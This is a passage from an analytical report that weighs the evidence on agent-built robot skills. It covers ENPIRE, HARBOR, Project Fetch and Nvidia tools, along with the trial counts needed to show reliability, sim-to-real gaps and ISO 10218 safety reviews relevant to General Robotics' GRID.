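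Xiao and colleagues defend the measure because a useful robot has to recover from its mistakes, and their robots see each failure before trying again. That is reasonable for a pin that misses its hole, but less reassuring for a graphics card, which a bad first try could damage. Pins had to succeed 50 times in a row, but the paper doesn't otherwise give the number of physical trials behind its success rates. For graphics cards, it reports only a "high success rate".

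The experiments also show that success in simulation doesn't guarantee success on a real robot. The researchers compared Codex (using GPT-5.5), Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7), and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.6). All three solved Push-T in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real table, which the researchers blame on friction and other conditions that varied between attempts.

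On an easier version of Push-T, Codex reached its first success in 55 minutes when it could look at images directly. It took 72 minutes with no images, using other readings in the logs, and 99 minutes when it had to call a separate image-reading model, which suggests that an extra tool can slow an agent down.

In simulated kitchens, ENPIRE beat both an earlier GR00T model and a coding agent that did no experiments of its own. All the methods were tested on the same 40 starting scenes per task. One of ENPIRE's programs used ordinary motion planning to move the gripper above an object, then handed control to GR00T. The researchers then used the same approach on a real robot to pick up scissors and cut a zip tie. This is good evidence for General Robotics' view that an agent can use a robot foundation model as one skill among several.

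In the kitchens, the system also showed a weakness that GRID may share, since both find objects by giving a neural network a written description. With the original descriptions, the network found at most 14 of 20 objects. When the agent could reword them, for example asking for a "stick" instead of a "cream cheese stick", the network found 17.

### How much robot time and human work it took

ENPIRE ran on up to eight identical stations. Each had two six-jointed YAM arms, three or four depth cameras and a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. Adding robots made the work faster but less efficient. The robot-hours below are the elapsed time multiplied by the number of stations.

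| Task | One station | Eight stations | Robot-hours, one station | Robot-hours, eight stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | More than 1.5 | 5.3 |

For Push-T, eight stations cut the waiting time by 60% but used about three times as much robot time. The robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, and this idle time increased as the team grew because the agents had to keep up with each other's work. The amount of text that the language models processed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. Xiao and colleagues didn't publish the cost in money. The pin run with 86 ideas took about three hours, compared with 40 minutes for the run in the table.

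The times also exclude set-up. People had to install and connect the robots, define the tasks, record the examples and judge early versions of the reset programs. They also gave the agents a working training codebase built around a method that several of the same researchers had published in 2025. The paper says that ENPIRE mastered pin insertion faster than that method, which relies on human help during training, but ENPIRE's time is counted only from when the environment is ready. "Fully autonomous" describes the second stage of the work, and even then somebody has to look after the machines; the paper thanks five people for operating the fleet.

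Some of the set-up can be reused for later tasks. After the pin task, the agents wrote a summary of what they had learned. The researchers removed the recordings and trained networks from that task, then gave the summary to agents starting on the graphics card task. These agents also did well, but the paper reports no comparison with agents that lacked the summary, so it's unclear how much it helped.

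### Training in simulation first

Auto-Engineering builds and tests a skill in simulation before it reaches the robot. *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that works in much the same order. Given a simulator and a task description, its agents install the software, build the virtual scene, write the reward function, train a policy and tune the training settings.

Each stage has to pass a test before the next one starts. For example, after an agent writes the code for moving an arm, HARBOR sends random commands and checks that the arm reaches the commanded positions. If it doesn't, the agent gets an error report and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, HARBOR prompts a person for help. These tests can catch a broken controller early, but they can't show that the finished skill will do what the user wanted.

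The researchers trained each simulated policy five times from different random starting points and tested each version 4,096 times. They ran only ten physical trials for each policy. The table shows the results for policies trained in Nvidia's Isaac Lab, alongside those for rewards written by Eureka using the same language model, amount of time and task code.

| Task | Eureka in simulation | HARBOR in simulation | HARBOR on a physical robot |
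|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three cubes | 0% | 88.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Putting an object in a drawer | 0% | 93.9% | 6 of 10 |
| Lifting a box with two arms | 99.7% | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Grasping with a dexterous hand | 93.5% | 96.7% | 9 of 10 |

HARBOR's big advantage over Eureka on the first two tasks came partly from human-written advice. The researchers credit this advice for HARBOR's success at stacking, where the reward for each step has to wait until the previous step is complete. On the drawer task, HARBOR detected from the robot's behaviour that it was hitting the drawer or not lifting the object high enough, while Eureka never found the problem.

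The drop from simulation to the physical robot is more important for GRID. Cube stacking succeeded 88.5% of the time in simulation but only half the time on the real robot, so an agent that relied on the simulated score would have overestimated its reliability. The choice of simulator mattered too. Policies for lifting the box succeeded every time in another simulator, MJLab, but only twice in ten attempts on the robot. People also gave HARBOR recordings of real movements so that it could adjust its simulated physics, and feedback on how widely to vary the conditions.

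HARBOR also provides the closest published parallel to GRID's claim that later skills take less time. With notes from earlier runs, it redesigned the reward for cube stacking in 30 minutes instead of four hours. This was an eightfold speed-up, compared with about sixteenfold if a GRID skill goes from four hours to 15 minutes. But HARBOR was repeating a task it had already solved, so its result is little evidence of how fast it could learn to pour from a test tube after learning to stack cubes.

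Training isn't always worthwhile, and current coding agents given a choice often control a robot directly or write a program for it. But in Wang and colleagues' simulated football task, agents with a graphics processor and a training library trained policies, and only trained policies won. That supports General Robotics' decision to let GRID's agents train a network when existing skills aren't enough.

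For simpler jobs, code plus a few existing networks can be enough. Ren and colleagues, whose system learns from videos, also tested their agent on a real arm before giving it any practice. It succeeded in all nine trials, three each of picking up a block, hanging up a mug and putting a cup in a microwave. GPT-6 Astra, choosing each movement directly, succeeded in five. The agent used separate networks to find and grasp objects, much as GRID's agents do, so the comparison favours this kind of harness over the language model alone. But nine trials are few, and the narrow-shelf task still required practice in simulation.

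### Connecting an agent to an unfamiliar robot

ENPIRE's agents started with robots that already worked, so its results can't show how quickly an agent could onboard a new one. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It divided eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, and that team finished its tasks in about half the time. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, had trouble even connecting to the robot.

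In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first instruction, and approved commands and each move to a new task. Claude had to connect to the dog's camera and laser distance sensor, write a program to drive it, track its path and detect the ball.

On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Claude working alone took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361, so Claude's time alone was 95% shorter than the first team's and 97% shorter than the second's. These reductions are close to the 99% that General Robotics claims, and Claude is a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not specifically trained for robotics.

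However, the human teams are a weak baseline, because a robotics engineer who knew the dog might have connected it much faster. The dog also came as a finished product with its own sensors, whereas a factory arm may have a gripper and a camera from two other manufacturers. Claude did not have to calibrate a camera to within a fraction of a degree.

Claude connected to the robot quickly, but it also failed at the task that gave the project its name. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. A person steering by hand could do this with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did it.

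Claude alone wrote 1,045 lines of code, about as many as the team without AI. The team that worked with Claude in 2025 wrote 10,309 lines and took almost 19 times as long as Claude alone.

### Nvidia's tools for robotics agents

Nvidia turned some of these ideas into products in autumn 2026. Isaac ROS 5.0 includes documentation and ready-made workflows designed for AI agents. Washabaugh describes one workflow that helps an agent adapt FoundationStereo, a network that judges distance from a pair of cameras, to a developer's own cameras and surroundings. Another combines the steps for picking up an object and putting it down. AgenticROS, a project from the camera maker RealSense, lets agents control robots that run ROS.

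At the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November, Nvidia presented tools for training robots. Isaac Lab 3.0 lets researchers use agents to set up simulated training environments. The Video to Data workflow turns recordings of people into simulated robot demonstrations, similar to the video example General Robotics described in September. GR00T 2 has an interface that lets an agent run several skills in order and recover from errors. Docca also mentions that a company called MicroAGI automatically builds and calibrates a simulation, then uses GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables with a YAM arm, but Docca gives no success rate.

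Nvidia did publish some measurements with these releases. It says its new library for FoundationPose, a network that tracks an object's position and angle, runs up to 5.5 times faster. On one test of dexterous manipulation, Isaac Lab 3.0 with the Newton physics engine processed training data up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version with an older engine. Without a demonstration, GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 40%. With one demonstration per task, the average rose to 71%.

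These figures measure computing speed and a robot model's ability, not how long an agent takes to set up a robot with Isaac ROS or how often it gets the set-up right. The releases therefore show that Nvidia expects agents to do this work, but not how much engineering time the agents save. The releases also make GRID less unusual, since a capable team could now assemble parts of the same process from free tools.

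### How far this supports General Robotics

Of the company's claims, fast onboarding has the best outside support, at least for well-documented robots. If Claude could connect to a robot dog and program its basic functions in about ten minutes, onboarding an industrial arm in two hours is believable, even with calibration. *Project Fetch* can't confirm that onboarding the same arm used to take General Robotics' experts a month.

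Creating and deploying a skill in as little as two days is also plausible. ENPIRE's agents trained precise skills in a few hours, which would leave more than a day for building the environment and testing. But some of HARBOR's finished skills failed half the time on a real robot, so a skill deployed in two days may still be unreliable.

The evidence for skill transfer is weaker. ENPIRE's stations were identical, and HARBOR trained a policy for each robot instead of transferring one between robots. Docca gives no time for GR00T 2's transfers between robots. For model ingestion, the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes Nautilus, a system that gives policies, robots and tests a common format so that a coding agent can connect them and check that they work together. That resembles GRID's approach, but it doesn't establish that ingestion takes 20 minutes.

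All these systems used different robots and tasks from GRID's, and most of the researchers were testing their own work. Nvidia has a stake in General Robotics, but ENPIRE didn't test GRID. A direct comparison would be fairly easy because Nvidia has published ENPIRE's code. General Robotics could test GRID with the same arms and pins, and report how long it took, how much people helped, and how often the first try worked.

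## How would anyone know that a quickly made robot skill is reliable?

A successful demonstration shows that a skill can work. Factory managers also need to know how often it works, how long each cycle takes, whether the robot recovers from mistakes, how much help it needs and whether people can safely work near it.

Small differences in the success rate matter a great deal. An arm that handles a part every 30 seconds for 20 hours a day makes 2,400 attempts. At 95% success, it fails 120 times a day. If someone needs five minutes to sort out each failure, that is ten hours of work, so the robot may save no labour. At 99%, the work falls to two hours, and at 99.9% to about 12 minutes.

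These numbers change if the robot can recover from its own mistakes. An arm that detects a missed grasp and tries again loses a few seconds instead of taking up five minutes of someone's time. But a robot can't pick up a spilled sample and pour it again, so a test of pouring should report first-try success separately from success after retries.

The test should also run at working speed. *LABIT*, a 2026 benchmark for industrial assembly, ran its robot slowly for safety, which accounts for most of its long assembly times. Even at that speed, screwing steps succeeded only 80% of the time on average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that changing how often a robot updates its movements changes the system being tested. A success rate measured at low speed may therefore not hold once the factory speeds the robot up.

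### How many trials it takes

The simplest test is to run the skill many times and see whether it ever fails. If a robot succeeds 99% of the time and the trials are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is 0.99^n. For ten trials that is about 90%, so a clean run of ten is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99%, the run has to be long enough that a robot at exactly 99% would have no more than a 5% chance of completing it:

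0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that a skill succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9%, it takes 2,995. The table applies the same calculation to shorter runs, at 30 seconds per trial.

| Successes in a row | Time | Lowest success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 37% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 74% |
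| 20 | 10 minutes | 86% |
| 50 | 25 minutes | 94% |
| 299 | 2.5 hours | 99% |
| 2,995 | 25 hours | 99.9% |

Showing 99% reliability therefore takes longer than General Robotics' best time for onboarding a robot. It would fit easily into the two days the company gives for a new skill, but showing 99.9% would take more than half of that time.

A good skill can still fail this test. A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. A company can allow one failure if it decides to beforehand, but it then needs 473 trials, which take almost four hours.

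Most published tests are much smaller. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of physical trials at 20 to 40. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests how well GPT-6 Astra controls robots, has three physical trials per task. Three trials per task can be enough for an average across many tasks, but they provide little evidence about any one task.

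Results that include failures are uncertain too. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, ten trials leave a margin of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. HARBOR's cube-stacking skill, which worked in five of ten physical attempts, could therefore have a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that narrowing the margin to ten points takes about 100 physical trials. It also describes how to compare two skills with fewer trials by scoring how far the robot got instead of only whether it finished. In one case, this reduced the number of trials needed from 80 to 18.

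The rule for when to stop testing also matters. If a team keeps testing until it sees 50 successes in a row, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time will reach that target after about 240 attempts on average. ENPIRE's agents were working towards runs of 50 successes, so the number of attempts before such a run is as important as the run itself.

All these calculations assume trials are independent, and robot trials often aren't. If an arm pours from the same tube 299 times in one morning, every trial has the same lighting, calibration and liquid. The result shows that the skill works under those conditions, but a different tube or the afternoon sun could still make it fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* explains that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many different objects the robot handles, not how many times it handles each one.

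*RoboCulture*, a project that automates biology experiments with a general-purpose arm, is a more useful example of reporting. The robot put a pipette tip into the wells of a plate with 99.0% success over 576 attempts, enough to show a success rate of at least about 98%. The researchers also reported placing the plate in six random positions, so readers can see how much the conditions varied. General Robotics could report its pouring task in the same way.

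### Ten good steps can make an unreliable job

Most useful jobs have several steps. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90%. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

This matters for GRID because its agents build jobs by combining skills. A job that combines ten skills can still fail one time in ten even if each skill succeeded in 99% of its tests, so the customer needs a test of the complete job. If the robot can retry each failed step once, and the second try works as often as the first, the job's success rate rises to about 99.9%.

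### How far simulation can replace physical trials

Simulation makes it practical to run 2,995 trials, but the results are useful only if they predict what the physical robot will do. Researchers usually measure this with the correlation between simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

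For simple tasks, the correlation between simulated and real results can be very high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 between its simulated picking results and 752 real picking trials. *X2Real* (2026) also reports 0.96 for general handling tasks, but 0.84 when it includes tasks that need precision.

The choice of simulator also matters. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real robots, using five robot models, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. Training the models briefly on data from the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.88. Each physical result came from only five runs, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

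Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make the simulated success rate correct. If three skills score 70%, 80% and 90% in simulation and 40%, 50% and 60% on the robot, the simulator ranks them correctly but overstates each success rate by 30 points. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every system it tested did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones, mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the virtual one and the robot easily knocked it out of place.

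The gap between simulated and real success rates can be far larger when parts have to fit together. *CoRMA* (2026) tested an earlier assembly method called FORGE, which was nearly perfect in simulation at meshing gears and inserting pegs. On the real robot, it succeeded 25% of the time with the gears and 12.5% with the pegs. A 99% success rate in simulation therefore justifies starting physical tests but doesn't replace them.

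Simulation seems to be an even weaker guide to how often a robot does something unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to household tasks, covering hazards such as spills and collisions. It tested the tasks in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, which is also built into GRID, and repeated some of them on a physical arm. The same kinds of accident happened in both settings. But across twelve matched conditions, each run 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the arm, the correlation between the two settings was 0.91 for task success and only 0.09 for safety violations.

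Peng and colleagues also found that between 6% and 21% of each trained model's successful simulated runs broke a safety rule. A test that checks only whether the drawer ended up open would miss a robot that knocked something over to open it. Counting violations alone can also mislead. About 80% of runs by models without extra training counted as safe, but in at least half of those the robot never touched the objects.

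Badithela and colleagues propose a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. They run some tests both physically and in simulation, measure how far the simulator is off, and correct its results:

estimated success = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) in the paired tests

Suppose a simulated arm succeeds in 96% of 1,000 pours, and a company repeats 60 of those pours with a real arm. The simulated arm succeeded in 95% of those 60, and the real arm succeeds in 80%. The correction is −15 points, so the estimate for the real arm is 81%. Running more simulations makes the 96% figure more precise, but the correction still depends on 60 physical trials.

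In the researchers' own pick-and-place tests, the method reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20% to 25%. It gave no reduction when simulated and real results were uncorrelated. A similar reduction would shorten the 299-trial test, which takes two and a half hours, by little more than half an hour.

### What robots can already do reliably in industry

In its 2026 assessment of autonomous robots, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. It judged the best robot for each task on reliability, speed, cost and transfer (how well the robot copes with new objects and places). It then put each task into one of five categories, from early research to production deployment. The assessment left out robots that follow a fixed script or need a person to steer them, which excludes most industrial robots in use.

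| Industrial task | Epoch AI's rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied items | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable in warehouses, according to roboticists |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots have plugged in accessible connectors, but none has tried the full task |
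| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Impressive single demonstrations, often slow and with little evidence of transfer |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

Warehouse picking works because the task is simple and a company can design the workspace to suit the robot. Epoch AI considers transfer the main bottleneck elsewhere, and advises readers not to assume it unless somebody has demonstrated it. This advice applies to General Robotics' promise that GRID can move a skill between form factors in as little as 1.5 hours. A fast transfer is of little use if the skill succeeds less often on the new robot, and the company has not published success rates from before and after a transfer.

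Epoch AI considers speed less important than reliability because robots, though typically three to ten times slower than people, can work 20 hours a day. Its assessment relies partly on companies' own videos and claims, because better evidence often doesn't exist. For example, the battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, which would be well ahead of most laboratory results.

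Companies have made bigger claims since then. In April the startup Generalist said its new model, GEN-1, reaches "production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills, which Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) put at 99%. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild AI had hundreds of robots running in factories by August. These reports suggest that factory use is spreading beyond simple picking, though the number of robots doesn't show how often they need help.

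Buyers are still cautious. In November the logistics company GXO agreed to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoid robots into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

### Safety when the robot or its task changes

Factories assess a robot's safety separately from its success rate, because an arm that almost never drops a part could still hit a worker. They usually do this under ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, which had a major revision in 2025.

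Part 1 of the standard covers the robot itself and is mainly for its manufacturer. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the parts it handles, the surrounding cell and the task. It is for the integrator, the company that puts the application together. General Robotics is an authorised integrator for Fanuc, so Part 2 likely applies to its work on Fanuc arms.

The integrator has to identify the hazards of the whole application, reduce the risks and check that the protective measures work. If the robot, gripper or task changes, somebody has to review the risk assessment and repeat the affected checks. Suppose an arm that used to move plastic caps now pours from glass tubes. The arm and its top speed may be the same, but a broken tube could cut someone, and the liquid may be harmful.

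The 2025 edition also includes requirements, previously in a separate document (ISO/TS 15066), for robots that share a space with people. It treats safe collaboration as a property of the application, because an arm that can safely hand someone a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife.

Not every software update needs a completely new assessment. Emergency stops and speed limits normally run on safety-rated controls separate from the software that chooses the robot's movements. If an agent improves how a robot pours without changing those controls, and the new movement stays within the speeds, forces and space the integrator has already assessed, the review may be short. A change that exceeds those limits needs more work, however quickly the agent made it.

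Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, a company that substantially modifies a machine can take on a manufacturer's legal responsibilities. Substantial modifications include digital changes that the manufacturer didn't plan for and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures.

General Robotics doesn't mention a safety assessment in its press release, so its two hours for onboarding probably leave that work out.

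### The public evidence on GRID in use

The best-documented user of GRID is HTX, the Singaporean agency. According to *How Dimension X Cohort 5 start-ups are building the next generation* (Yap, 2025), an article on HTX's own website, General Robotics was one of 11 startups that HTX selected from more than 270 applicants for an innovation programme. The company worked with HTX's robotics centre from March to July 2025, then showed a proof of concept in live trials. Each startup received S$100,000 in prize money.

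The year and a half that Kapoor mentioned to GeekWire goes back to the start of that programme, so it includes a trial that came with HTX funding. It is a good sign that the agency stayed on afterwards, but Yap gives no success rates, hours of operation or comparison with another system.

There is less evidence from the unnamed customers. Koetsier reports that GRID is "currently deployed" with some of them, which could mean anything from one arm in a test area to a fleet working every shift. Neither the press release, including its quotes from Fanuc and Galaxea, nor the coverage of it gives a success rate, a cycle time or a count of human interventions, and no customer seems to have published such figures since.

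General Robotics' answer is that GRID keeps monitoring deployed skills and feeds their failures back. This could produce much better evidence than a laboratory test, because the arm making 2,400 attempts a day would make 72,000 in a month, with the factory's real lighting and parts.

But monitoring starts only when the robot is already at work, so the customer has to deal with the early failures. It also records only the failures it can detect. If the arm fails 24 times a day and the cameras miss half of those, perhaps because a slightly underfilled beaker looks full, GRID would report 99.5% success instead of 99%. A customer could check the reported rate by having a person inspect a random sample of the finished work.

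Frequent improvements also make reliability harder to prove. Each time an agent changes a skill, the earlier trials become weaker evidence, because a fix for one tube may cause a new problem with another. If GRID changed the pouring skill every day, no version would complete the 2,995 trials needed to show 99.9% reliability on that one arm. General Robotics could avoid this by grouping several fixes, testing them together and leaving the new version unchanged long enough to measure it.
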